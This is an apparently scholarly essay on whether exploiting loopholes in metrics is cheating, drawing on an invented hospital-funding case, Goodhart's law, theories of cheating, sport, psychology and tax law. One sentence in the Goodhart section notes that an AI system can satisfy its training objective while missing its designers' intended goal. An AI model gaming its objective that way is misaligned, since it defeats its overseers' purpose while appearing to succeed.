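# Whether exploiting a loophole in a moral metric is cheating or doing good

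## What is a loophole in a moral metric?

A moral metric is a number or formal criterion by which people judge how much good someone has done. Charities count lives saved, governments count patients treated, and some philosophers hold that the total happiness in the world is the only thing that ultimately matters. Such counts let people compare options and hold one another to account. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits measurement more broadly with improvements in medicine, public safety and education. But some metrics have loopholes, which are ways to raise the count that defeat the purpose of counting. Using a loophole would naturally be called cheating, but that charge looks confused if the count really does measure goodness, because a higher count would then mean more good.

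### One fund and three hospitals

In an invented case, a charitable fund wants fewer people to die of operable disease, so it pays hospitals a fixed sum for each patient who is alive 30 days after surgery. Three hospitals sign up. Each can perform 100 operations a month and has more patients than that waiting. Before the scheme starts, 90 of every 100 patients at each hospital survive the 30 days.

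Hospital A spends money on infection control and better night nursing, and 94 of its patients now reach day 30. Hospital B keeps its care the same, but its managers turn away the eight sickest applicants. All eight will die without an operation, and four would have lived with one. The managers give their places to eight healthier people who could safely have waited. All eight of the new patients reach day 30, so B's count also rises to 94. Hospital C operates on the same people as before, with the same care. When four of them begin to die in the fourth week, its doctors keep them on machines until day 31 and then switch the machines off, so C also reports 94.

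The fund pays all three the same. At A, four people who would have died are alive. At B, four people died whom surgery would have saved, and the eight who took the places would have lived anyway. At C, nobody gained more than a few days on a ventilator.

The *value* in this story, meaning what is worth having or bringing about, is that people get well and go on living. The *measure* is the quantity the fund uses to judge how much of that value a hospital produces, which here is the number of patients alive on day 30. It is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for a value and leaves out part of it, since the fund doesn't count people who never got an operation or check what happens after day 30. The *purpose* is the reason for having the measure, here the fund's wish to prevent deaths. A *loophole* is a way to satisfy a rule or measure as written while defeating its apparent purpose. B's managers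 found one in the choice of which patients to admit, and C's doctors found one in the 30-day cutoff. *Gaming* is deliberately raising a measure without raising the value it stands for, and B and C both do it.

The word "deliberately" matters because the survival count can rise without anyone trying to raise it. If young families move into the district and the count goes up because the patients are fitter, nobody has gamed the metric. Aiming to raise the count is not in itself gaming either. A's managers may have hired the night nurses purely for the money, but the patients still survived.

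A metric's purpose is less clear than the story suggests. Suppose half the fund's trustees joined to prevent deaths and the other half to get people back to work quickly. B's healthier patients return to work sooner, so B's managers have served the second group's purpose while defeating the first's. Manheim lists this among the main ways metrics fail, because a committee whose members want different things may have no coherent goal, and then no metric can track what all of them want. People can also disagree about which outcomes are valuable. Some of C's patients, or their families, might have valued the extra days for saying goodbye, in which case C's doctors did a little good. Accusing someone of gaming a metric therefore involves taking a position on what the metric was for and what is worth having.

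### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that measures tend to become unreliable once people act on them. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was at the Bank of England when he made the point about statistics in *Problems of monetary management* (1975). He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, extended the law from monetary policy to accountability in general. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell independently made a similar claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). He argued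 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

These claims differ slightly, and the differences bear on who, if anyone, has done something wrong. Goodhart was talking about money. When a government tries to control the economy through one class of financial assets, that class stops being a reliable indicator, because financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets", according to an encyclopaedia explanation passed on by the Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000). That looks much like a loophole. But Goodhart's law also covers cases in which nobody is gaming the measure. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings by about a year, and restricts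 ring sales to slow population growth. The regularity collapses because couples marry without rings or have children without marrying.

Goodhart's 1975 wording is also too strong if read as a law without exceptions. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Places where people washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation held after governments pressed food workers and schoolchildren to wash their hands. The likely reason is that washing hands prevents disease, whereas buying a ring does not produce a child. Hospital A resembles the hand-washing case because its managers raised the count by achieving what it was meant to track. A measure can stay reliable under a great deal of pressure of that kind, but problems start when there is an easier way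 to raise it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. Only the kind they call adversarial is caused by a second party with its own aims. They classify Campbell's law as adversarial, and Campbell's examples support this. Supervisors in an employment office rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell calls this tactic "creaming", and hospital B does the same with its waiting list.

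Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will get worse under pressure. This can happen through statistical bad luck or people's ordinary behavior, as well as through someone exploiting a gap, so the law alone can't settle questions about cheating.

### Who set the measure?

Whether an accusation of cheating even makes sense depends a good deal on where the measure came from.

In the hospital case, other people set the metric and use it to reward or direct the hospitals. Schools under an examination board are in the same position, and so, it seems, is an AI system whose engineers train it on a stated objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the word "loopholes" for cases where such a system satisfies the objective but misses the goal its designers intended. On the standard account, cheating means breaking a fair rule to gain an advantage over others whom the rule also binds. That charge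 may fit the hospitals, because they accepted the fund's terms, the fund relies on their numbers to decide where its money goes, and any hospital that games the count draws money that an honest rival could have had. But it may not fit C, whose doctors broke no written term and whose patients were alive on day 30.

The case is different when someone sets the measure for herself. Suppose a surgeon resolves to save 50 lives this year. By December she has reached 46, so she fills her last week with four routine operations on people who were in no danger, and counts them. She has defeated the point of her resolution as thoroughly as C's doctors defeated the point of the fund's scheme. But nobody else relied on the tally or competed with her for anything, and she could have changed the rule at any time, so if she cheated anyone, it was herself. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the same distinction in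 a footnote about a teacher who alters marks, where they classify the case by whether the teacher is the one using the measure to make decisions or answers to someone else who is.

The remaining possibility is that the measure is itself the value, as it is according to some theories. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, treats total well-being this way. The fund treats its count as a sign of deaths prevented, whereas a utilitarian does not treat the total as a sign of some further good. A loophole needs a gap between the measure and its purpose, and on this view there is no gap. Suppose, absurdly, that somebody held the number of people alive 30 days after surgery to be the only good there is. By that standard, C's doctors did exactly as much good as A's. Most people would find this verdict monstrous, and they would be right to object that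 the theory leaves out nearly everything that makes survival worth having. But it would be strange to say that someone who acted on the theory had cheated it, since a theory of value is not a party to any agreement and has no competitors to protect.

A utilitarian still has to estimate well-being through proxies such as surveys, incomes or years of life. A ministry that raises reported happiness by rewording the questionnaire is gaming a measure in the ordinary sense, and a utilitarian can say so. Critics may also object that total well-being was always just a proxy for what people care about, including fairness, so there was always a gap between the two. They may be right, but they are then rejecting the claim that total well-being is the value itself, and the argument is about whether utilitarianism is true.

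People slide from treating a measure as a proxy for a value to treating it as the value itself, often without noticing. Manheim describes managers who forget that their measures are imperfect and come to treat them as identical to their goals, a confusion called surrogation. Strathern saw a similar change, this one with a moral side, in the history of university examinations. In a passage that Unintended Consequences quotes, she traces the numerical marking of candidates at Cambridge to a proposal of 1792 and remarks that "with measurement came a new morality of attainment", because once people could measure performance, they could set targets and aim for them.

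People who exploit a loophole sometimes defend themselves by claiming, in effect, that the measure is the value. Campbell recounts an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on each child's gain in an achievement test. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to items that would appear on the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, they argued that the agreed goal *was* a better score on that one test, so they had delivered what the schools had ordered. Most observers thought the affair scandalous, understandably, since a school has no use for a score on one particular test except as evidence of what a child can do. Calling the score the goal in a contract does not make it worth having for its own sake. The contractors' argument could work, if at all, only where the number serves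 no further purpose, and they were working to a measure set by other people who had such a purpose. Still, the line was not perfectly clear even to those who condemned them, and when Campbell wrote, people were still debating whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar items from other tests.

### Cheating and doing good are not opposites

Some acts are both cheating and doing good, some are only one of these, and some are neither. Whether someone cheated depends on how they treated a rule and the other people it binds, and whether they did good depends on what happened to the people affected.

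A doctor works at a hospital that ranks patients for urgent scans by a symptom score. She is worried about a patient for reasons the score does not include, so she falsely records that his chest pain wakes him every night. He gets a scan in two days instead of two months, and it shows a blocked artery. On the standard account she cheated, because she gained an advantage by breaking a rule that binds her colleagues, but she may well have saved his life. How much good she did overall is harder to say, because somebody else moved down the list. If her colleagues follow her example, the hospital will no longer be able to tell from the scores who is urgent, which is the corruption that Campbell predicted.

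The teacher in Manheim and Garrabrant's example cheats and does no good, at least in the version where he answers to a school. He changes the marks, but his pupils know no more than they did before. Hospital A's managers do good without cheating. They keep to the terms, save four more people a month, and collect the money.

The remaining case is doing no good without cheating. Hospital B is the natural example, provided that the fund's contract lets the hospital choose its patients. B's managers broke no term of the contract and falsified no records, but they let four people die whom their surgeons could have saved, and took the fund's money for it. Many people will feel that this is cheating, whatever the contract allowed. Whether they are right depends on whether cheating requires breaking a rule or can include following a rule while defeating its purpose.

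## When is getting round a rule cheating?

The standard account of cheating comes from the legal scholar Stuart Green, and by his account hospitals B and C probably did not cheat. Green (2004) argued in *Cheating* that cheating is a specific wrong, related to but distinct from stealing, deceiving and breaking promises. He complained that moral theorists had treated the word either as a neutral label for failing to cooperate or as a vague term of disapproval. He set out two conditions for cheating.

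### Green's two conditions

One condition of cheating is that the cheat breaks a rule that is prescriptive, mandatory, regulative and conduct-governing. A prescriptive rule sets out what people should do, rather than describing what generally happens. A mandatory rule must be followed, unlike advice. A regulative rule governs something that people could do without it, as a speed limit governs driving. It differs from a practice-defining rule, which creates the activity, as the rule for checkmate helps to create chess. A conduct-governing rule applies to the people who act, not to the officials who judge them afterwards.

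The other condition is that the rule is fair, the authorities enforce it even-handedly, and the person who breaks it intends to gain an advantage over someone with whom she has a cooperative relationship governed by rules.

The fund's 30-day term sets a payment for each patient who is alive on day 30, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a patient alive. A hospital whose patients all die on day 29 gets no money, but it hasn't disobeyed the term. The term is closer to a definition of success than to the kind of mandatory rule that a cheat breaks. The scheme presumably has other rules that a hospital could disobey, such as a duty to report deaths truthfully. If a fourth hospital, D, listed four dead patients as living, its managers would be breaking a mandatory rule to get money, and Green could call them cheats, but B's managers and C's doctors reported accurate figures.

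The accurate figures do not settle the matter, because although cheats usually hide what they are doing, Green denies that they have to. Berman finds his argument persuasive in *On the Moral Structure of White Collar Crime*, a review of Green's later book. Green's example, as Arnold recounts it in *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing*, is a driver who cheats but deceives nobody by using the soft shoulder of the highway to get past a traffic jam. Arnold suspects that such a driver still hopes the police won't identify him, though he accepts that other examples would make the point. So B's managers could not clear themselves of cheating merely by showing that they had refused the sickest applicants openly. The absence of any rule in the scheme against doing so does count in their favor.

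The requirement of fairness can excuse people who plainly did break a rule. The fund pays the same for a frail patient as for a fit one, so a hospital in a poor district, whose patients arrive sicker, may earn less for better work. Suppose D is such a hospital and falsifies the four records to make up the difference. If the reporting rule belongs to a scheme that was unfair to D from the start, Green's account suggests that D lied without cheating. Uneven enforcement can have a similar effect. In *What is Wrong with Tax Evasion?*, Green (2009) gives ten reasons why the norms against evading tax seem so unstable, including arbitrary enforcement and the sense that "everyone else is doing it".

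Cheating also involves gaining an advantage over someone. B's managers gained one over the fund and their honest rivals, and they had a cooperative relationship with both. But they were not trying to get ahead of the eight people they turned away, and letting a patient die for a fee is much worse than cheating him. So turning those people away, the worst thing the managers did, would not be cheating even if it had broken a rule.

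Intention matters too. Suppose one of C's doctors kept a dying woman on a ventilator until day 31 because the woman's son was flying home to see her. The doctor did what her colleagues did, and the hospital received the same payment, but she was not seeking an advantage over anyone. Green treats "altruistic cheating" as a puzzling case. The doctor who invented night-time chest pain to get her patient a scan shows why, since she broke the rule for somebody else's benefit.

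### Triflers and strategic fouls

Much of the philosophical writing on cheating is about games. Bernard Suits held that a game consists of a goal and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and that players accept these rules just so that they can play. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, gives the example of a boxer, whose goal is to have his opponent on the floor for a count of ten. Shooting the opponent would achieve this efficiently but would not win a boxing match. Suits calls the rules that exclude such methods constitutive, and thought anyone who breaks one has failed to play the game at all.

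If so, a cheat can never win, because he was never playing, which sounds right for chess but odd for baseball. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, recalls an objection that Craig Lehman raised in 1981. Many fans believed that the pitcher Gaylord Perry threw an illegal spitball, but nobody wants to say that no baseball game took place whenever he pitched. MacRae answers that rules can exclude a move in different ways. An illegal chess move is void, so it isn't part of the game. In hockey, holding back a faster opponent is against the rules but still part of the game, and officials impose a penalty to restore the advantage the faster player had earned. The fund's terms do neither to B and C. The survival of a patient whom B picked for his fitness still counts, and it carries no penalty.

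In his later book *The Grasshopper*, Suits sorted bad players by what they fail to respect. The cheat wants to win but does not respect the rules. The trifler follows the rules but isn't trying to win, like a chess player who makes only legal moves but uses them to arrange his pawns in a pretty pattern. The spoilsport cares about neither the rules nor winning. A magazine column on tabletop games, *Cheats might break the rules, but spoilsports throw them away completely*, lists breaches of a game's unspoken rules and etiquette as unsporting behavior, separate from cheating.

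B's managers look most like triflers, since they made only legal moves and were not trying to do what the fund wanted. But the chess trifler gives up his chance of winning, whereas B collected as much money as A. And if the goal of the scheme is just a high count, B's managers were trying to reach it by permitted means, which makes them good players rather than triflers.

The analogy with a game is also limited because the hospital scheme has no reason to rule out an easy route to its goal, as long as patients end up better off. In a game, an easy route can ruin the achievement even if nobody is hurt. Suits imagines a man who wants to reach a town to hear a concert and can't understand why a rule forbids the quickest route. Another man supports the rule because he is in a race and wants to get there the hard way. The fund is like the concert-goer. If a hospital discovered a cheap pill that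 kept every patient healthy, no trustee would accuse it of taking a short cut. The ease of B's conduct therefore can't be what is wrong with it.

Games also contain rule-breaking that many people do not regard as cheating. Suits noticed that some rules carry a fixed penalty, and that breaking the rule and accepting the penalty can be good tactics, in hockey for example. A basketball team that is losing near the end may commit a strategic foul to stop the clock, and everyone watching knows why. The foul seems to meet all of Green's requirements for cheating, because the team breaks a fair and fairly enforced rule to gain an advantage over its opponents. Green lists "strategic cheating" among the puzzling cases.

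The dispute over such fouls has lasted for decades. Imbrišević (2018) reports in *The Strategic Foul and Contract Law* that defenders think the game's conventions must supplement its written rules, while critics say that deliberate rule-breaking for advantage is morally wrong, spoils the game or is a form of cheating. One possible defense is that the penalty, such as a free throw, works as a price for fouling. The rule against fouling would then not really be mandatory, and Green's account would not apply. But a penalty is not always a price, since a driver who can easily afford a speeding fine is still not permitted to speed.

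Some philosophers accept the strategic foul so long as the offending side pays full compensation. Imbrišević replies that the compensation the rules prescribe often fails to restore the fouled side. His objection would be much stronger in a hospital. Suppose the fund fined hospitals for each patient they refused because of sickness, and B's managers found that refusing them was still profitable. They could break the rule openly, pay every fine and owe the fund nothing, even though the fines couldn't restore a patient who died after being refused.

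MacRae puts more weight on concealment than Green does. He argues that in sport, whether a player has cheated depends crucially on whether the officials miss it, and that a player can turn an ordinary foul into cheating by deliberately avoiding detection. His example of gaming the rules is diving in soccer, where a player falls over untouched to win a free kick, exploiting the limits of what a referee can see. This reliance on detection suits a sport whose referees can correct a foul immediately. It is less convincing for the driver on the soft shoulder, who seems to have cheated the people in the queue whether or not a police officer was watching.

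Gamesmanship usually means using legal tactics that decent players disapprove of, such as slowly retying a shoelace to unsettle an opponent who is about to serve. Players do not always agree about which tactics count, and their views change. In *Hacking Pickleball*, Schneier quotes an account of a player who realized that he could jump over the corner of the zone near the net where volleying is forbidden and hit the ball from the far side without breaking any rule. The other players could have called it cheating, but they liked the shot, which is now called the "Ernie". In a comment on Schneier's post, a follower of roller derby says that some teams found they could score and keep winning by moving extremely slowly, which the fans hated. The sport eventually allowed the tactic but shortened penalties, which made the game worth watching again.

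### What to call B's conduct

People who think B's managers did wrong might say that the managers acted in bad faith, which is a different wrong from cheating, or that they broke an unwritten rule. They might also say that anyone who defeats the purpose of a practice for his own gain has cheated, even if the rules allow it.

The charge of bad faith is the easiest to support. B's managers knew what the fund was trying to buy, and they took its money without supplying it. People who make an agreement generally owe one another some respect for its purpose, and they can fail to show it without breaking any term. Tax lawyers draw a comparable line between evasion, which breaks the law, and avoidance, which stays within its wording. Green (2017), in *Tax Evasion as crime*, treats cheating as part of what is wrong with evasion and leaves open how far his analysis helps with avoidance.

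Green's distinction between lying and merely misleading is a useful parallel. Berman illustrates it with President Clinton's sworn denial that he had had "sexual relations" with Monica Lewinsky. The court had supplied a definition that, read literally, covered some acts and not others. If the only act between them fell outside it, Clinton's answer was true, although he plainly meant it to mislead. Green argues that misleading is less wrong than lying, other things being equal, because the listener is partly responsible for the conclusion she draws. B's managers could similarly argue that the fund wrote a careless contract and drew its own conclusion from the figure of 94. That might reduce their guilt towards the fund a little, but not towards the patients, who had no part in writing the contract or interpreting the figure.

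Not everyone accepts that loopholes involve bad faith. Katz (2010) argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* that most of them do not come from a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose. But it is hard to deny that B's case involves such a mismatch.

The idea of an unwritten rule is also plausible. Green's two conditions don't require a rule to be written, and most people would say that someone who pushes into a queue has broken a rule. In the philosophy of sport, Fred D'Agostino argued in 1981 that every game has an "ethos". He meant the unofficial conventions that determine how players and officials apply the rules in particular circumstances, according to a passage that the website Carmelics takes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport*. A game's written rules may forbid some kind of contact, for instance, while everyone on the court knows how much of it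 the referee will ignore. Defenders of the strategic foul use this idea to excuse breaches of the written rules, but one could equally use it to condemn conduct that those rules allow.

If the hospitals in the scheme understood "each patient" to mean patients admitted in order of medical need, then B broke a shared rule, and Green's account could apply after all. Similarly, C's doctors broke one if everybody understood "alive on day 30" to mean recovering. But it is hard to show that such an understanding existed and that people regarded it as binding. A new scheme may not have had time to develop any conventions, and an old one may have developed bad ones. The staff who creamed off the easiest applicants in Campbell's employment office all worked under the same rating system. If every office does this, creaming becomes the ethos, but that makes it no better for the people who most need help.

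Breaking a shared understanding is not always cheating either. In *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, MacRae describes a custom in professional basketball. When the result is beyond doubt and the leading team has the last possession, its player holds the ball until time runs out, and the other team stops defending. Occasionally someone takes advantage of this to score and improve his statistics. Most players think this is wrong, and MacRae agrees, because it breaks an implicit agreement. But he denies that it is cheating, because the player breaks no rule, the referee has nothing to penalize, and basketball players are supposed to try to score. So, MacRae notes, not every convention of a sport belongs to its ethos in D'Agostino's sense. An understanding about which patients a hospital must admit is more plausibly part of an ethos, because it would help to settle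 what the fund's terms mean.

MacRae's own view is that sports exist to bring out certain kinds of excellence, and that their rules serve this end. In the central cases of cheating, he holds, someone violates a sport's norms to obtain a false or unearned victory, and the violation damages the contest and is morally wrong. Rosie Ruiz joined the 1980 Boston Marathon less than a mile from the finish and was recognised as the winner for about a week. B's managers resemble her in one respect, since they reached the same figure as A without doing the work it was supposed to show.

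By appealing to purpose, MacRae can also condemn cases that an account based on advantage would not cover. If two teams deliberately injure each other's best players, and those players were equally good, neither team gains. MacRae still calls this cheating, because it deprives the injured players of the chance to compete and the spectators of the contest they came to see. Similarly, if every hospital in the fund's scheme turned away its sickest applicants, none would gain on the others, but the scheme would no longer serve its purpose.

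Even so, MacRae doesn't think that defeating the purpose of a sport is sufficient for cheating. Players who take bribes to lose a match defeat its purpose completely, but he calls them corrupt rather than cheats, since they are not trying to win and have not broken the game's constitutive norms. His account of cheating requires some violation of those norms, so it doesn't straightforwardly imply that B's managers cheated, whatever they have in common with Ruiz.

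They would count as cheats on a purely purpose-based account, but it is hard to establish what the purpose is and who decides. Horn, in *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games*, discusses Casey Martin, a golfer with a circulatory disorder who asked to ride in a cart on a professional tour that required players to walk. The case reached the US Supreme Court in 2001. As Horn describes it, the majority accepted that a cart would not alter the purpose of golf, while Justice Scalia replied that nobody could ascertain what that purpose was. Horn finds the same problem in the *Zelda* video games. Players discovered that they could skip a difficult maze by turning the controller upside down, and the producer of the series has said that he enjoys solving puzzles in ways that feel slightly illicit. If a game's makers are pleased by an unintended solution, it is hard to say that the solution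 defeats their purpose.

But Horn also gives an example that counts against the view that cheating requires breaking a rule. In one of the games, the hero can pay a shopkeeper to guess which of two chests contains a key. He can also bring a magic lens that shows him what is inside. No rule of the shop seems to forbid the lens, but using it looks very much like cheating. Horn explains this by saying that the hero has an unfair advantage over the shopkeeper. (He adds that the player cheats nobody, which raises the separate question of whether people can cheat at their own goals.) An unwritten rule would explain the example equally well, since a shopkeeper who sells guesses has made it fairly clear that customers are supposed to guess.

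Organizations that write rules can decide which conception to adopt. Magic Judges, a site that explains the tournament rules for a trading card game, takes the narrow view that a player who believes he is breaking a rule to gain an advantage has not cheated if his play turns out to be legal. Golf's rules on amateur status took the broader view. The 2016 edition of the USGA's *Rule 7* barred amateurs from any action "contrary to the purpose and spirit of the Rules". If the fund's contract had included a clause like that, B's managers would have broken a mandatory rule, and there would be much less doubt about calling them cheats. The trustees would then have to agree on what the purpose was, since some wanted to prevent deaths and others wanted people back at work.

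According to MacRae, the philosopher of sport J. S. Russell concludes from disagreements of this kind that "cheating" covers so many different wrongs that it has no distinctive core and is practically useless. MacRae replies that loose uses of a word don't show that it lacks a central one, just as saying we love strawberry ice cream doesn't make the idea of love useless for understanding marriage. MacRae seems right. Hospital D and Rosie Ruiz are clear cases of cheating, and we say something definite about what they did when we call them cheats.

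But Russell's doubts have some force in the case of B. Calling B's managers cheats doesn't specify whether they broke a promise, misled the fund or neglected their patients, which are different complaints from different people. As the case stands, "bad faith" describes what they did to the fund more accurately than "cheating" does. If all the hospitals had understood from the start that nobody would pick patients to raise the count, the rival hospitals could fairly call it cheating too, though the patients' complaint would be the same either way.

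### How people judge loopholes

Psychologists have tested whether people are more lenient towards someone who exploits a loophole than towards someone who openly refuses a request. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) found that both children and adults expected a child to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for defying a parent, and thought the loophole was funnier. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) suspected that this leniency would disappear when the behavior was immoral. In one of their examples, a husband tells his wife to stop seeing Bill, so she leaves Bill and begins an affair with Ted, which might be more insulting than a flat refusal.

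In the first study, 360 American adults read 12 short stories in which one adult told another what to do. Half of the participants read neutral stories. In one of these, a man is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen when his housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he moves to the living room and keeps bouncing it there. The other half read stories about moral violations. In one, a man called Finn takes a package from a neighbor's porch. When his friend tells him to put it back, he does, then takes a different package. Each participant saw only one ending to each story, in which the listener complied, refused or used a loophole. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much trouble the listener would be in, how upset the speaker would be and how funny the speaker would find it.

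In the neutral stories, participants expected the loophole to bring 1.14 points less trouble than refusal, and they thought the speaker would be less upset and more amused. In the moral stories, the difference in trouble was only 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .18), and participants no longer expected the loophole to amuse the speaker more than refusal would. Parece and colleagues describe loopholes in the moral stories as being as bad as refusal, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal. With a standard error of 0.18, the result is compatible with loopholes bringing between zero and about 0.6 points less trouble than refusal. There is better evidence that loopholes reduced expected trouble less in the moral stories than in the neutral ones (p = .002).

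The second study suggests that some leniency toward loopholes remained in the moral stories. Another 150 adults saw the refusal and the loophole side by side and chose which would cause more trouble. The researchers expected that participants might now judge the loophole worse in the moral stories, but they still usually judged the refusal worse, even when the story was about something like theft. Participants chose the loophole as worse about 15% of the time in the neutral stories and 32% in the moral ones, based on converting the reported regression coefficients into percentages.

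These results are limited evidence about how people judge loopholes themselves. Finn steals a package from a neighbor whether he keeps the first one or swaps it for another. His friend has good reason to be angry about the theft, and the clever reading of the instruction may add nothing to that anger. The acts in the moral stories were already wrong before anyone looked for a loophole, so the stories cannot show how people judge cases where the loophole itself determines whether an act is wrong. The participants were also predicting how the speaker would react, and people can expect someone to be in trouble without thinking that he deserves it.

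Research on legal rules comes closer to the case of B, because it separates the wording of a rule from its purpose. Parece and colleagues summarize an experiment by Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) in which participants read about people who broke either the letter of a law or its spirit. Participants tended to think that someone who defeated a law's purpose while obeying its words was morally to blame but had not violated the law. They thought that someone who broke the words without defeating the purpose had violated the law but was not to blame. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) also found that people consider someone culpable for breaking the spirit of a law even when he obeys its letter. Bregant and colleagues (2019) found that children between four and nine became more lenient with age towards someone who breaks the wording of a rule but respects its purpose.

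If people judge contracts as they judge laws, most would blame B's managers but accept that the managers had kept to the fund's terms. These experiments did not test whether people would call what the managers did cheating.

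## Where do loopholes come from, and whose purpose do they defeat?

Hospitals B and C collected the fund's money because the contract paid for survival to day 30, while the trustees wanted more than that. People usually explain loopholes this way, as a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. Drafters have to choose the words before cases arise, so the rule will cover some conduct it has no reason to cover and miss some that it should. Katz (2011), in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, calls this the mismatch theory and remarks that people have found it self-evident since Roman times, but he thinks it is almost surely wrong. If he is right, it is harder to blame people for using loopholes, because there may have been no clear purpose to defeat.

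### The mismatch view in tax law

Tax cases fit the mismatch view well. In *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 US Supreme Court case, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor, and she wanted to sell those shares for herself. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend, which the law taxed more heavily than a capital gain. But shareholders could receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganization, which the statute defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another under the same owners' control. So Gregory set up a second company, which did no business except to receive the Monitor shares and pass them to her when she dissolved it six days later. She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain.

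The tax tribunal that first heard the case ruled for her because her actions fitted the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and it set her motive aside. But it ruled against her, holding that she had not done "the thing which the statute intended", since the statute concerned reorganizing businesses and she had no business to reorganize.

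The United Kingdom put a test of this kind into law in 2013, as the general anti-abuse rule. The rule lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage if the advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement is abusive. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge thinks a scheme was unreasonable, the taxpayer keeps the advantage if a reasonable person could disagree. The judge considers whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether the scheme has contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it exploits shortcomings in the provisions.

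If the fund adopted a similar test, C's doctors would probably fail it, because it is hard to imagine a reasonable defense of keeping patients on ventilators until a payment date. B's managers would have a better chance of passing. Surgeons sometimes refuse patients who are unlikely to survive, and half of the people B turned away would have died even with an operation, so the managers could argue that a reasonable hospital might have drawn the line where they did. The test lets some bad conduct go unpunished so that the authority can't punish people for conduct whose status is honestly in dispute.

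### What counts as the purpose

The Court wrote of what the statute "intended", but a statute cannot intend anything, and people who ask about its purpose may mean different things. Samaha (2025), in *Workarounds in Law*, discusses a definition by the legal scholars Farber, Gould and Stephenson, who describe a workaround as something that appears consistent with formal law but inconsistent with the purposes, intentions or expectations associated with it. Those purposes, intentions and expectations can differ from one another.

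The most obvious candidate for a rule's purpose is what its writers intended. Another is the rule's function, meaning the effect that explains why people keep the rule, whether or not anyone planned it. A third is its best justification, the reason that would make the rule most worth having. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended something close to this last approach in *Law's Empire* (1986), arguing that judges should read the law in the way that shows it in its best light.

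In the hospital scheme, the verdict on B could depend on which candidate we use. If half the trustees wanted fewer deaths and the other half wanted people back at work, their intentions give no single answer. Suppose also that, after ten years, donors renew the scheme because its payments keep small surgical units open, a benefit nobody thought of at the start. B's conduct serves that function as well as A's, because both bring in the money. But the best justification for paying hospitals per survivor is presumably that surgery can save people who would otherwise die, and B's managers defeated that purpose, whatever the trustees intended.

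Each candidate also has a weakness. Authors often fail to foresee the case in dispute. The members of Congress who wrote the reorganization rule, for example, may never have thought about companies that last six days. If function determines purpose, a rule's harmful effect can count as its purpose. If a scheme survives only because it enriches hospital managers, then enriching them is its function, and a manager who diverts money from patients serves that function. A judge who looks for the best justification may enforce the rule she wishes the authors had written.

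Which candidate matters probably depends on the complaint. If the fund accuses B's managers of bad faith, it has to point to a purpose that the managers knew about or should have known about. That will usually be what the trustees intended, as far as they made it clear. One can complain that the managers did no good without settling the scheme's purpose, because it is enough that four people died whom surgery would have saved.

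### Katz's counterexamples

Katz offers three kinds of case that he thinks the mismatch theory cannot explain. The first is religious. Suppose a man needs $1,000 for a year and his religion forbids lending at interest. He sells his watch to a neighbor for $1,000 and agrees in advance to buy it back in a year for $1,100. Nobody has made a loan, but the neighbor has turned $1,000 into $1,100. Katz says believers have usually felt free to use devices like this. He adds that Jesuits advised a man who wanted to fight a duel to tell his opponent where he would be walking, so that he could fight in self-defense when the opponent turned up. If the mismatch theory were true, Katz argues, these believers would be exploiting God's failure to word his commandments tightly enough, and the devout clearly don't see themselves as doing that.

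The argument treats religious authorities as more permissive than they have been. Stein Hain's *Circumventing the Law* traces how rabbis reasoned about legal devices such as selling leavened food before Passover, and finds that they prohibited some as evasion, permitted others as avoidance, and disagreed about a class in between. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that the sale and repurchase contract was lawful. So at least some authorities seem to have judged that a device kept to the words of a commandment but defeated its purpose.

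On the mismatch theory, a workaround that the authority accepts is not a loophole. A believer who thinks that God chose his words with care can conclude that God deliberately left room for the workaround. Samaha makes a similar point about secular law by comparing it with software. Some versions of Microsoft Excel had a lookup function that could retrieve only a limited number of characters, and the company's own support page recommended combining two other functions instead. Users who followed this advice weren't defeating the designers' purpose. The designers of a law may be just as receptive to workarounds, since they can't foresee every problem and an easy workaround spares them the trouble of redrafting. But Samaha adds that workarounds also reduce the pressure on them to repair the law.

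An authority's silence is weaker evidence that it accepts a workaround than a support page is. A legislature, for example, may leave a loophole open because its members can't agree on how to close it. An authority can also accept a workaround only on its own behalf. If the fund found out what B was doing and renewed the contract unchanged, B's managers could reasonably say that the fund no longer had a complaint, but the patients they turned away would still have one.

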